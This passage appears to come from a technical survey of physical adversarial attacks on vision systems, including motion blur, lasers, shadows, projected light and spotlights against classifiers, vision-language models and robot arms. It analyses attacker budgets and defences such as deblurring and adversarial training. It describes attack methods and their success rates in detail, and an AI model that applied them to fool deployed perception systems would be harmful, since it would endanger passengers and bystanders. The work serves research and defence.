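| Laser beam | A coloured line on the object | Indoors and outdoors, level not reported | Any |
| Reflected or coloured light | A coloured patch | Sunlight, torchlight or coloured lamps | Any |
| Shadow | A dark patch and whatever casts it | Sunlight, or a torch in the dark | Any |
| Flickering lamp | Probably an ordinary lamp | Indoors, with a short exposure | Chosen from labels that suit the stripes |
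| Lens ghost | Little, except from near the camera | Indoors, dusk and night; failed at noon | Chosen |
| Triangle against vision-language models | A small coloured patch | Torchlight, level not reported | Any |

The first three attacks and the last leave a visible mark on the object. They are argued to be stealthy because people won't find the mark suspicious, but the evidence for this is example photographs rather than tests with observers. Duan and colleagues concede that a laser beam can look less natural than a well-disguised printed pattern, but point out that the beam has to appear only at the moment the camera takes the picture.

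In daylight, attacks that use sunlight have an advantage over those that use lamps and projectors because they get stronger as the surrounding light gets brighter. A flat mirror can at most roughly double the direct sunlight on a surface, while a typical shadow removes about 85 percent of the light. Clouds weaken both attacks, and Wang and colleagues also expect reflected light to fail in fog and rain. A laser concentrates its power in a small area, and *Adversarial Laser Spot* reports daytime attacks that use spots of laser light instead of a beam.

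Whether an attacker can choose the wrong label depends largely on how many numbers the attacker controls. Man and colleagues tested this in simulation on an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 labels. A ghost of 3 by 3 coloured cells, or 27 numbers, always produced some wrong label. Getting a chosen label almost every time took at least 15 by 15 cells, or 675 numbers, and success fell sharply at 10 by 10. A beam, patch or shadow set by fewer than a dozen numbers is far below that level. Zhong and colleagues could keep a wrong label stable once they had found it, but they couldn't choose it in advance.

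## How the attacker's limits are set, and how they differ from pixel norms

A success rate means little unless the reader knows the limits set on the attacker. Blur and light attacks have no common scale for these limits. Some researchers limit the length of a blur, others the power of a lamp or the colour difference between two photographs.

### Kinds of budget

| Budget | Typical setting | What it doesn't limit |
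|---|---|---|
| Blur length or largest shift | 3 to 40 percent of the picture's width | The damage to small objects |
| Blend of the sharp and blurred pictures | A share between 0 and 1 | The length of the full blur |
| Lamp or projector power relative to room light | 1.3 to 6.7 times the room light in the stop-sign tests | Where the light falls and how fine its pattern is |
| Ranges of physical parameters | Contrast within 10 percent | The size of the change in a particular picture |
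| Pixel or colour difference between two photographs | A few steps out of 255 on average | Strong changes in a small area |
| Naturalness score | BRISQUE, compared across attacks | Whether the object is still recognisable |
| Human recognition | People name the object | Whether an attacker could produce the change |

Limits on blur length are usually set relative to the size of the picture, but the harm depends on the size of the object. The sound attack on pedestrian trackers, for example, could move the picture by at most 3 percent of its width to either side. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, that allows a total swing of 115 pixels, almost three times the width of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide.

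*Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) instead mixes the sharp picture with a blurred one and limits the blurred picture's share. An equal mix is what a real camera would record if it paused in the middle of its path for half the exposure, which is different from a blur of half the length. The share has to be considered together with the length of the full blur, since half of a nine-pixel blur does more damage than half of a three-pixel one.

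Ranges of physical parameters are most convincing when someone other than the attacker sets them. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, uses a blur model from the sensor's manufacturer. Two of the model's four parameters set the target's position, one sets how widely the blur spreads it, and one sets its intensity. This blur comes from the sensor rather than movement, but a camera maker could publish a similar range for how far a stabiliser's lens can travel.

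The same range of brightness and contrast changes can have very different effects on different pixels and different pictures. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021), which tests a network on handwritten digits, lets contrast vary by 10 percent and brightness by 1 percent. If contrast multiplies each value and brightness adds to it, a white pixel can darken by 28 steps out of 255, but a black pixel can brighten by fewer than three. Shen, Hu and colleagues point out in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) that brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright picture and easier to see in a dark one.

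OPAD, the projector attack of Gnanasambandam and colleagues, has to stay within both the projector's range and a limit on the change in the photograph. In the main experiment, this second limit was 0.05 for $L_\infty$ attacks, or about 13 steps out of 255. The hardware sets the projector's range, but Gnanasambandam and colleagues used only the middle of it, because at the bright end a small change in the input causes a large change in the light. They criticise the laser-beam attack for having a "practically unbounded" magnitude. The beam's power and width do bound it, but nothing keeps the photograph close to the original.

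Limits on the average difference between two photographs have another weakness. Huang and Ling measured their projector attack, SPAA, in several ways and compared it with a single coloured square. The table gives three of these measures for the attacks on ResNet-18. SSIM is a similarity score, so a higher value means a smaller change.

| Projected light | $L_2$ | Colour difference | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
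| SPAA, weakest setting | 6.30 | 2.70 | 0.940 |
| SPAA, strongest setting | 11.61 | 4.79 | 0.846 |
| One coloured square | 8.03 | 2.40 | 0.976 |

SPAA's weakest pattern makes the smallest change by $L_2$, but the square makes the smallest change by the other two measures, even though Huang and Ling describe it as a strong, visible pattern. The square's measured change is small because it covers only a small part of the picture and the scores are averages over the whole picture. An attacker who only has to keep the average low could therefore use a conspicuous patch.

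### Ordinary changes measured in pixel norms

Suppose a black area meets a white one, and a sideways blur averages every three neighbouring pixels. The last black pixel now averages two black values and one white one, so it rises from 0 to 85. The first white pixel falls from 255 to 170. Each has changed by a third of the full range, more than ten times the usual limit of 8/255. If the attacker blends the blurred picture with the sharp one, the share $z$ of the blurred picture has to satisfy

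$$z\cdot\frac{255}{3}\le 8,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z\le 0.094$$

The pixel-norm budget therefore allows only about 9 percent of a three-pixel blur at a black-and-white edge.

A much longer blur hardly increases the largest change in any pixel. With an odd blur length of $n$ pixels, the pixels next to the edge change by $(n-1)/2n$ of the range. This is 85 steps for a three-pixel blur, 119 for a 15-pixel blur, and never more than half the range. The $L_\infty$ norm therefore differs little between a slight blur and one that makes small lettering unreadable.

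The $L_2$ norm separates them better because a longer blur changes more pixels. Along one row and in one colour channel, the squared changes add up to

$$\frac{n^2-1}{12n}$$

If a vertical edge runs the full height of a colour picture with 224 rows, the total $L_2$ change is about 12 for the three-pixel blur and 29 for the 15-pixel one. Both are far above 3, a common limit for pictures of this size. The change also depends on the picture's content, since a sideways blur doesn't alter plain sky or a perfectly horizontal edge.

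Changes in lighting lead to the same mismatch. Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and add 0.1 to every value. The $L_2$ change is

$$0.1\times\sqrt{224\times224\times3}\approx 39$$

The common $L_2$ limit allows a uniform brightening of no more than two steps out of 255. Brightening every pixel by about 26 steps exceeds that limit 13 times over, although the picture is only somewhat lighter and the object is as easy to recognise as before. The $L_\infty$ limit is nearly as strict about exposure. With the usual camera response, a 7 percent drop in light darkens a white pixel by about eight steps, which is the whole $L_\infty$ limit.

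Papers also use the same name for different measures. Huang and Ling's $L_2$ values are only about 1.2 times their $L_\infty$ values, which would be unlikely if both norms covered the whole picture. More likely, they calculated each norm over the three colour values of a pixel and then averaged across pixels. If so, SPAA's 6.3 steps would correspond to an ordinary $L_2$ distance of at least 5.5 in a 224-by-224 picture. Even their faintest attack would then be nearly twice the common limit of 3, and a reader who compared 6.3 directly with 3 would get roughly the right ranking only by luck.

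### One path against 150,528 directions

The same 224-by-224 picture has 150,528 colour values. Under the $L_\infty$ limit, each can change independently, so the allowed images form a box with 150,528 dimensions. Even an attacker who pushes every value to one of its two extremes has $2^{150{,}528}$ patterns to choose from. The $L_2$ limit gives a ball with the same number of dimensions.

A straight, steady camera movement has only two parameters, its length and its angle. *Estimation of motion blur kernel parameters using regression convolutional neural networks* (2023) considers 99 lengths and 180 angles. These give 17,820 combinations but only 13,034 different kernels, because many combinations cover the same pixels. Most of the duplicates are short. *Estimation of non-uniform motion blur using a patch-based regression convolutional neural network* (2024) notes that short kernels tend to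 have fewer distinct angles. An attacker limited to these blurs could try all of them on a photograph.

Motion and lamps can produce almost none of the noise patterns in the box. Suppose the noise raises one pixel of a clear sky by eight steps and lowers the next by eight. Motion would average neighbouring pixels of the same colour and change nothing, while an ordinary lamp would brighten both. A projector comes closer because it can light small areas separately, but it can't reach shadows or control colours that the surface doesn't reflect.

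The two sets of images therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Both include very weak blurs and slight changes of brightness. A three-pixel blur falls outside the box at any sharp edge, and moving a camera or adding a lamp can produce almost none of the noise inside the box. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem as a common objection to pixel norms, the family of measures written as $\ell_p$. Critics consider the threat model too weak because real attackers don't have to keep within the limit, and too strong because it assumes complete control of the classifier's input.

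The sets also differ in shape. As the share of a fixed blur rises from 0 to 1, the image moves along a straight line from the sharp picture to the blurred one. Changing the gain and offset moves it across a flat, two-dimensional sheet. Shifting the camera or moving a lamp usually produces a curve. For example, if a picture of one white dot on black is shifted ten pixels to the right, the midpoint of the straight line between the two pictures is an image with two grey dots, but a five-pixel shift gives one white dot in a new place.

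In a box or a ball, any mixture of two allowed images is also allowed, so a search can easily take an unconstrained step and then bring the result back within the limit. On a curve, the search has to adjust the physical parameters themselves, as ABBA does with its shifts. Putting a box around the whole curve avoids this difficulty, but most of the images in such a box aren't blurs of any kind. Brückner and Lomuscio tested a box that let each pixel vary independently between the darkest and lightest values in its neighbourhood. Even with neighbourhoods of only 3 by 3 pixels, they found a wrong label in 196 of 197 cases.

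### Why similar limits differ in strength

Two attacks that use the same kind of limit can still be hard to compare. The table gives the largest blurs in several studies as fractions of the image width.

| Study | Stated limit | Share of the picture's width |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA on dataset photographs | Shift of 0.4 along each axis | 40% |
| Sound attack on trackers | 3% to either side | 6% |
| Nan and colleagues, ImageNet | 15-by-15 kernel | About 7% |
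| Nan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5-by-5 kernel | 16% |
| Brückner and Lomuscio, CIFAR-10 | 9-by-9 kernel | 28% |

Relative to picture size, the 15-pixel kernel is less than half as long as the five-pixel one, because the ImageNet pictures are much larger. Relative to the object, the 15-pixel kernel could again be the longer one if the object is small in a wide picture.

ABBA's limit also allows shifts too large for its 15 copies of the picture to blend into a smooth blur. Inception-v3 takes pictures 299 pixels wide, so a shift of 0.4 is about 120 pixels, which puts neighbouring copies about eight pixels apart. If the photograph contains a white vertical line two pixels wide on a black background, a sideways shift with equal weights turns it into 15 separate grey lines, each with a brightness of 17 out of 255. A steadily moving camera would spread the same line into an even haze with a brightness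 of about 4 (ignoring the response curve in both cases). A classifier may react to the regular stripes, which no steady camera movement would produce. ABBA's unequal weights can make some of the stripes much stronger.

Because the limit applies to each axis separately, a diagonal shift can be about 169 pixels long, 1.41 times the longest horizontal shift. Guo and colleagues give this as the main reason ABBA worked best at about 45 degrees, but they didn't compare directions at the same total length.

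Brückner and Lomuscio's results allow a rough check, because their square kernels also make diagonal blurs longer. On ResNet18, straight blurs with a 5-by-5 kernel caused errors on an average of 18 out of 50 images, and diagonal ones on 25.5. But a diagonal line in a 5-by-5 kernel is nearly as long as a straight line in a 7-by-7 kernel, which caused errors on 27.5 images. Diagonal blurs were therefore no more harmful than straight ones of about the same length, which supports Guo and colleagues' explanation, although the images were only 32 pixels wide.

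The direction of the blur matters for handwritten digits. The two diagonals of a 5-by-5 kernel have the same length, but one caused errors in 4 of 45 cases and the other in 14. This is probably because handwriting tends to lean to the right, so the less harmful blur runs along the strokes and the more harmful one runs across them. Under a limit on length alone, both blurs would count as equally strong.

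Benchmarks with a few fixed strengths can miss much of the range available to an attacker. ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of artificially degraded photographs, applies each kind of damage at five preset levels. Shen and colleagues estimated how much visual information each picture lost and divided the scale from no loss to total loss into 40 equal parts. ImageNet-C's motion blurs covered only a third of the scale, compared with 97 percent for a test set with randomly chosen settings. A classifier's ImageNet-C score therefore gives little information about many of the slighter and stronger blurs an attacker could choose.

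### Whether the picture still shows the object

A large blur can remove the evidence a person needs to name the object. Suppose a zebra's stripes repeat every 15 pixels, and the camera moves steadily across them by 15 pixels during the exposure. Each pixel on the coat then averages one dark stripe and one light stripe, which makes the coat an even grey. If the outline is also unclear, neither a person nor a program could distinguish the animal from a grey horse, and "horse" would be a reasonable answer. Noise that changes each pixel by at most eight brightness steps can't hide black and white stripes. Strong glare also destroys evidence, because a pixel at full white no longer depends on what the surface looks like.

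One of the four reviewers of Guo and colleagues' paper objected that an adversarial image should look the same as the original or share its high-level features, which motion blur can change. The reviewer also considered blur a poor choice for an attacker, because a blur detector could filter out heavily blurred pictures and ordinary deblurring could repair slightly blurred ones.

Another reviewer thought the attack was worthwhile as long as it could deceive unprepared systems and people, and found most of the pictures natural enough to do so. The critic accepted that unprepared systems were at risk but still doubted that the attack was practical. According to the summary of the reviews, three reviewers favoured Guo and colleagues' paper, and the fourth remained opposed after their reply.

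Supporters argue that the physical event matters more than the size of the change in the pixels. Guo and colleagues point out that motion blur occurs whenever something moves fast enough during the exposure, and Shen and colleagues note more generally that real-world changes are often much larger than the small distortions in adversarial research. The attacks can also be cheap, since several of the lighting attacks need little more than a torch and a paper cut-out. If a car misreads a blurred stop sign and drives on, its passengers are in danger whether or not a person could have read the sign from the same photograph.

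The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. If no one could recognise the object, the error doesn't show that the classifier is worse than a person at recognising objects, but the system that relies on it may still be unsafe. Errors on recognisable pictures call for a better classifier, while errors on unrecognisable ones call for a way to decline to answer or a camera with a shorter exposure. Supporters also have to show that harmful blurs are common or easy to cause.

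A test with people could distinguish these kinds of error, but Guo and colleagues didn't run one for ABBA, and most of the lighting studies include only example photographs.

The closest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who tested 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image damage, including motion blur and changes of brightness. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. After excluding people who failed checks on their attention and understanding, the researchers had about 70,000 answers for damaged pictures. They measured the damage as

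$$\Delta_v=\max(0,\;1-\mathrm{VIF})$$

where VIF, short for visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. A value of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means that nothing useful remains.

As the damage increased, people's accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster past a point that depended on the kind of damage. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. For a blur that imitates frosted glass, the published scores imply that people, who saw each picture only briefly, averaged about 82 percent accuracy, while a standard ResNet-50 averaged about 47 percent.

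This result weakens the objection that errors on blurred pictures prove little. It doesn't refute that objection for ABBA, because Shen and colleagues used ordinary blur rather than blur optimised against a classifier. Their results for other kinds of blur may not apply to motion blur either, because people responded in much the same way to five kinds, including Gaussian and defocus blur, but their response curve for motion blur was different.

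The turning point could still serve as a budget. An attacker could use any blur as long as most people still recognised the object, and an error within that limit would be a clear fault in the classifier. VIF alone couldn't enforce this limit because, according to Shen and colleagues, it isn't suited to geometric changes. ABBA's largest shift moves the object by about 60 pixels on average while blurring it. VIF would probably count much of that displacement as lost information, even though moving the object hardly affects whether people recognise it.

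### The case for keeping pixel norms

Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers don't have to obey pixel norms, but defend robustness within them as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. A small $\epsilon$ was originally meant to keep the change too faint for people to notice. Within such a limit, the correct answer stays the same, so a wrong label is clearly a classifier error. If a change is noticeable and alters the picture's meaning, they argue, "it wouldn't be reasonable to expect the model's outputs to remain unchanged". Pixel norms therefore largely avoid the dispute over whether blurred objects are still recognisable.

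They also argue that no one can define exactly when two images have the same meaning. A researcher could train a second network to decide this, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, so a proof that relied on the second network would be worthless.

The argument is a serious problem for budgets based on naturalness scores. BRISQUE is a fitted formula rather than a deep network, but an attacker could still adjust a picture until it scored well. The argument is much weaker against limits on blur length or lamp power, which a researcher can state exactly without judging how natural the image looks. It applies again when a neural network produces the blur or lighting, as in the bokeh attack, because the attacker may be exploiting that network instead of the optics.

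Mangal and colleagues also describe pixel norms as the basis for work on other changes. A rotated picture usually lies far outside a small pixel-norm ball, but researchers can limit the angle of rotation in a similar way and adapt the same methods. The range from 0 to 1 for the share of a blurred picture is another example, since it is a one-dimensional ball.

Mangal and colleagues also claim that training against pixel noise can improve robustness to other changes, and cite two studies that found this. But ABBA's blurs fooled the noise-trained version of Inception-ResNet-v2 more often than the ordinary one. There is therefore better evidence that methods carry over from pixel norms to blur than that robustness does. Mangal and colleagues also cite research linking pixel-norm robustness to better transfer learning and more interpretable predictions, which would be benefits even if no attacker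 ever used pixel noise.

The definition of robustness itself doesn't require a pixel norm. Let $S(x)$ be the set of images that an attacker can make from $x$. The classifier $F$ is robust at $x$ if

$$F(x')=F(x)\quad\text{for every } x'\in S(x)$$

The set of changes allowed to the attacker can be a pixel-norm ball or every blur up to a chosen length, and the choice affects what a proof of robustness guarantees. For pixel norms, Mangal and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy under any attack within the limit is at least the share of images that it labels correctly and that have a robustness certificate. They assume that images of different classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart and that the true label doesn't change within $\epsilon$ of an image.

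Both assumptions are reasonable for a small $\epsilon$, but a long blur can break them. If photographs of a zebra and a grey horse can blur into the same picture, no classifier can label that picture correctly in both cases. A certificate that the label stays "zebra" under such a blur would guarantee an error whenever the animal was the horse. A useful blur budget must therefore be short enough to keep pictures of different classes distinguishable, and that limit varies from picture to picture.

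## Defences that restore the image or train on blurred and relit images

A defender can try to remove blur from an image before classifying it, or train the classifier on blurred and relit images. Both approaches help against ordinary blur and lighting. The evidence that they stop an optimised attack is weaker, especially for blur, because few researchers have repeated the attacker's search against the defended system.

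### Removing the blur first

Guo and colleagues tried two ready-made deblurring networks, DeblurGAN and DeblurGANv2, on ABBA's pictures and on ordinary motion blur with equal weights. They measured the benefit as

$$r=\frac{s-s'}{s}$$

where $s$ is the attack success rate before deblurring and $s'$ the rate afterwards. For kernels of 15 to 35 weights, DeblurGANv2 usually removed more than half of the ordinary blur's success. It always removed a smaller share of ABBA's, and this share shrank as the kernels grew. With the older DeblurGAN, the two kinds of blur differed much less.

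The training data may explain the difference. DeblurGANv2 was trained on blurs made by averaging successive video frames, which weights the frames equally, so its training did not cover unequal weights like ABBA's. One reviewer of Guo and colleagues' paper called the comparison unfair for this reason and asked for a deblurrer trained on adversarial blur. Guo and colleagues added that test in their supplement. The table gives success rates in percent for blurs computed on Inception-v3. Even the "ordinary" blur in the table has an optimised direction and length, and only its weights are fixed.

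| Blur and network | No deblurring | DeblurGANv2 | DeblurGANv2 retrained on ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA: Inception-v3 | 65.3 | 31.4 | 22.9 |
| ABBA: Inception-v4 | 31.1 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| ABBA: Inception-ResNet-v2 | 30.0 | 18.4 | 16.8 |
| Ordinary: Inception-v3 | 36.4 | 15.2 | 26.4 |
| Ordinary: Inception-v4 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 18.1 |
| Ordinary: Inception-ResNet-v2 | 18.5 | 4.7 | 13.7 |

The reviewer was partly right that ABBA's resistance came from the deblurrer's training. Retraining lowered ABBA's success by a further 8.5 percentage points on Inception-v3, but by less than two points on the other two networks. It also made the deblurrer much worse at removing ordinary blur. An attacker who could choose between the two blurs would now use the ordinary one against Inception-v3 and succeed on 26.4 percent of images, down from 31.4 percent before retraining.

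The data only partly support the opposing reviewer's claim that ordinary deblurring can repair slight blur. The reviewer pointed out that, for small kernels, deblurring worked even better on ABBA than on ordinary blur. But the success rates in the table match those for ABBA's main setting of 15 weights. At that setting, nearly half of the successful attacks on Inception-v3 and more than three quarters of those on Inception-v4 still worked after deblurring with DeblurGANv2.

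Guo and colleagues didn't test the blur detector that this reviewer also suggested, but other work indicates that one would need little computation. Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, trained a small network to recognise the type and severity of blur, and it ran ten times faster than their object detector. Detecting blur doesn't solve the problem, though. If a car ignored every blurred picture, an attacker could leave it with no images to use by shaking the camera, and the car's own movement would often do the same.

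The attacker in these deblurring tests also didn't know about the deblurrer. DeblurGANv2 is a neural network, so gradients can pass through it, and an attacker who knew about it could use ABBA to search for a blur that still fools the classifier after deblurring. Those attacks would probably succeed more often than the ones in the table.

Deblurring is also slow. Sayed and Brostow's system took 12 times as long to process a picture when it deblurred the picture first. They compared deblurring with training the detector on blurred pictures, using average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with missed and false detections. On REDS, a collection of pictures with blur made from video frames, deblurring raised the score from 24.4 to 31.8, while training on blur raised it only to 29.2. On RealBlur, a collection of photographs with real camera blur, deblurring left the score at about 29, while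 training raised it to 35.6. The deblurrer was trained on averaged video frames, which probably explains why it helped only on REDS. The best system used the blur recogniser to choose between networks specialised in different blurs, and scored 32.6 on REDS and 36.4 on RealBlur.

### Random blur and the worst blur

Training on damaged pictures can mean two quite different things. Let $\phi$ stand for the settings of a blur or a lamp, such as length or colour, and let $T(x;\phi)$ be the picture $x$ after the change. Random training minimises the average loss over settings drawn by chance:

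$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[L(\theta,\,T(x;\phi),\,y)\big]$$

Worst-case training, usually called adversarial training, searches for the most harmful setting for each picture and trains on that:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}L(\theta,\,T(x;\phi),\,y)\Big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of changes within the budget. Suppose that one in every hundred allowed blurs makes a network mislabel a picture. A test with random blurs would record a 1 percent error rate, but an attacker who found the harmful blur would succeed every time. ImageNet-C, with its five preset strengths, is a test of the random kind, and Sayed and Brostow point out that all its motion blurs follow straight lines. A shaking camera traces a more complicated path.

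Worst-case training takes a lot of computation. ABBA takes up to ten gradient steps per picture, so a network trained on fresh ABBA blurs would need about eleven passes over each picture instead of one. Lighting attacks that work by trial and error can need hundreds of queries. Many researchers therefore use random changes, and some call this adversarial training too.

Training on randomly blurred pictures works well when the test blur resembles the training blur. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied the share of training pictures with Gaussian blur from zero to 100 percent. They tested it on pictures that all had the same blur. Blurring 5 percent of the training pictures brought most of the benefit. Larger shares added little and made the network worse on sharp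 pictures, particularly when the blur was strong.

Training on blurred images also helps much larger models. *CAD2DMD-SET* (2025) tests how well the vision-language model InternVL2.5-26B reads the displays of measuring instruments. The model scored 88.89 percent for text accuracy after fine-tuning on 10,000 sharp pictures. When about a fifth of the pictures had motion blur of varying direction and strength, it scored 95.16 percent, reducing the error by more than half.

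A network trained on one kind of damage doesn't necessarily resist another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier separately on three strengths of Gaussian blur and three of Gaussian noise. Blur training improved accuracy on new blurred pictures, and the strongest blur helped most, but this didn't carry over to other kinds of damage. The paper used preset blurs and noise, despite the word "adversarial" in its title.

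None of these three studies tested an optimised blur. Guo and colleagues came closest, by training on optimised blur and testing on ordinary blur. When they added 200,000 ABBA pictures to the 1.1 million ordinary ones used to train Inception-ResNet-v2, its error rate on ImageNet-C's motion blurs fell from 73.0 to 53.2 percent. Training on optimised blur therefore helps against ordinary blur, but they didn't compare it with training on 200,000 random blurs, which might have worked as well or better. They also didn't run ABBA again on the retrained network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training protects against the attack itself.

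### Training against optimised light

For lighting, Hu and Shi did attack the retrained network. They made 1.35 million training pictures by adding light in each of 27 fixed colours to 50,000 photographs. The retrained ResNet50 correctly labelled more than 90 percent of pictures lit this way. Optimised triangles of light still fooled it 69.4 percent of the time, down from 87.9 percent before retraining, and the average number of queries rose from 185 to 568. High accuracy under preset lights was therefore a poor guide to accuracy under attack, although the extra queries would matter if each one required a photograph.

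Zhong and colleagues considered training on the worst shadow for every picture but found it too slow, because the search for that shadow would have to run again in each round of training. They trained on shadows with random corners and darkness instead. They report that this made their attack significantly harder and slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) describes retraining on attacked pictures as the main defence against brightness attacks generally, and adopts it.

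*Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) instead adds an adaptive threshold map to each picture, giving the classifier information that a shadow hardly changes. The map typically records whether each pixel is lighter or darker than its surroundings. If a shadow darkens a whole neighbourhood by the same factor, these comparisons stay nearly the same except along the shadow's edge. The defence therefore suits shadows with large, even interiors better than patterned light, which changes the comparisons throughout the picture. The paper didn't test the defence on attacks that use more complicated equipment.

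### Whether training on pixel noise carries over

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested three versions of ResNet-50 against the worst changes in hue, brightness and contrast within fixed limits. One version was trained normally, one on pixel noise using the method of Mądry and colleagues, and one on worst-case combinations of pixel noise, colour changes, brightness, contrast and rotation. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

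| Training | No attack | Hue | Brightness | Contrast | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 0.0 |
| Pixel noise | 62.4 | 38.1 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 28.9 |
| Combined changes | 60.0 | 51.0 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 20.9 |

Noise training didn't help against changes of brightness. The worst brightness change lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points and the ordinary network's by 6.9. Training on combined changes reduced the drop to 2.3 points, but that network started with such low accuracy that the ordinary one still labelled more pictures correctly under the worst brightness change. A defender who expects only mild changes of brightness or contrast would do better with no special training.

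Training on combined changes is more useful when an attacker can combine several changes. On the public leaderboard *CARBEN* (2022), the network trained this way kept 36.21 percent accuracy under an attack that combined several changes but not pixel noise, compared with 8.95 percent for the network trained on noise.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) likewise found that training under the $L_\infty$ limit did not generalise to other attacks. Training under the $L_2$ limit did better, and including other attacks in the training added little protection. These results and ABBA's success against noise-trained networks indicate that pixel-noise training is a poor substitute for training on the changes a defender expects.

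### A robot that stopped seeing colour

Training can also remove information that a system needs. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Their attack, FLARE, shines a single spotlight on the workspace and varies its hue, saturation, colour brightness, intensity, height and beam width. The attacker has no access to the model's gradients, so the search tries 300 settings and favours those that make the arm fail and stray far from its normal path.

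The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks that the model SmolVLA completed, with 500 attempts per figure. Retraining used images with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness.

| Tasks and model | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial: original | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Spatial: retrained | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Object: original | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
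| Object: retrained | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| Ten mixed tasks: original | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| Ten mixed tasks: retrained | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 |

A random spotlight already caused most of the original model's failures. Optimising the light increased the danger of each failure more than the number of failures. On the mixed tasks, the arm strayed up to 115.5 centimetres from its normal path under optimised light, compared with 61.6 centimetres under random light.

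Watanabe and colleagues found that the retrained model looks almost immune because it learned to ignore colour. When they gave both models black-and-white pictures, the original failed almost completely, while the retrained model did about as well as in colour. Its training had shifted hue by up to 180 degrees in either direction, enough to turn a red object cyan, without changing the correct movement. The simulated tasks didn't expose this problem because they rarely require the robot to tell apart objects that differ only in colour.

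In a test on a real arm, the robot had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. In normal light, the original SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8 percent of 80 trials and the retrained one in 48.8 percent. The published percentages imply that the retrained robot chose the right ball and completed the task 39 times and picked the wrong colour 37 times, so its choice of colour was close to chance.

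Watanabe and colleagues then repeated the training with every change except hue. This version, ChromaGuard, succeeded in 95.0 percent of trials in normal light and 88.8 percent under the spotlight, compared with 21.3 percent under the spotlight for the original. The improvement was much smaller on another model, $\pi_{0.5}$, which often confused the colours even before retraining. Its success rate rose from 47.5 to 51.3 percent in normal light, well within the margin of error, and from 18.8 to 55.0 percent under the spotlight.

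ChromaGuard makes a good case for choosing the changes to training images carefully. It gives a formula for worst-case training but samples changes at random, because searching for the worst case would take too much computation. Its training images also never include the shifts in apparent hue that a coloured lamp can cause.

### Why random light belongs in the comparison

Without the random spotlight for comparison, FLARE's results would considerably overstate the effect of the search by including failures that almost any strong lamp causes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, make a similar comparison for simulated household robots that follow written instructions. Their attacker controls the brightness of one light for the whole house. The table gives the percentage of previously successful runs that failed. In the last column, the attacker can also switch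 the light off and on during the run.

| Robot model and task | Random brightness | Searched brightness | Searched, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC: find an object | 23.23 | 60.38 | 96.23 |
| SPOC: fetch an object | 75.00 | 100 | 100 |
| SPOC: visit every room | 23.75 | 52.44 | 70.73 |
| FLaRe: find an object | 12.20 | 47.27 | 52.73 |
| FLaRe: fetch an object | 17.27 | 68.81 | 93.58 |
| FLaRe: visit every room | 15.08 | 57.48 | 74.80 |

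Random brightness alone caused failure in 12 to 24 percent of cases on five of the six tasks, and in 75 percent on the fetching task. The 75 percent figure may rest on very few runs, since SPOC's percentages on that task are consistent with as few as eight runs.

The comparison still favours the search, because the random attack gets one try per run, while the search tests two brightness levels in every round and stops as soon as the robot fails. If each random try had an independent 23 percent chance of causing failure, four tries would succeed 65 percent of the time, more than the 60 percent that the search achieved on SPOC's first task. Real tries on the same run aren't independent, so 65 percent overstates how often four random tries would succeed, but a fair test would give both methods the same number of tries.

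Some of the failures may have nothing to do with light. For SPOC's first task, the random result fits 23 failures among 99 previously successful runs, and the searched result fits 64 among 106. No single number of runs fits both percentages, which suggests that the robot succeeds on different runs each time, even in normal light. Repeating every run in unchanged light would show how many failures occur anyway. Li and colleagues do include a good control for the timing of the switches, in which the same number of switches happen at random moments. This worked nearly as well on most tasks, and the attacker's chosen moments added 1 to 19 percentage points where there was room for improvement.

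### Adding radar

Radar doesn't depend on visible light, so combining it with a camera might help a car cope with a blurred picture. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested this with two object detectors and three programs that estimate distance. It applied eight attacks to stored pictures from a car's front camera: three conventional blurs, an extra lens, and vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blur. The motion blurs imitate those that Poltergeist produces with sound, but the study used preset strengths instead of searching for effective ones.

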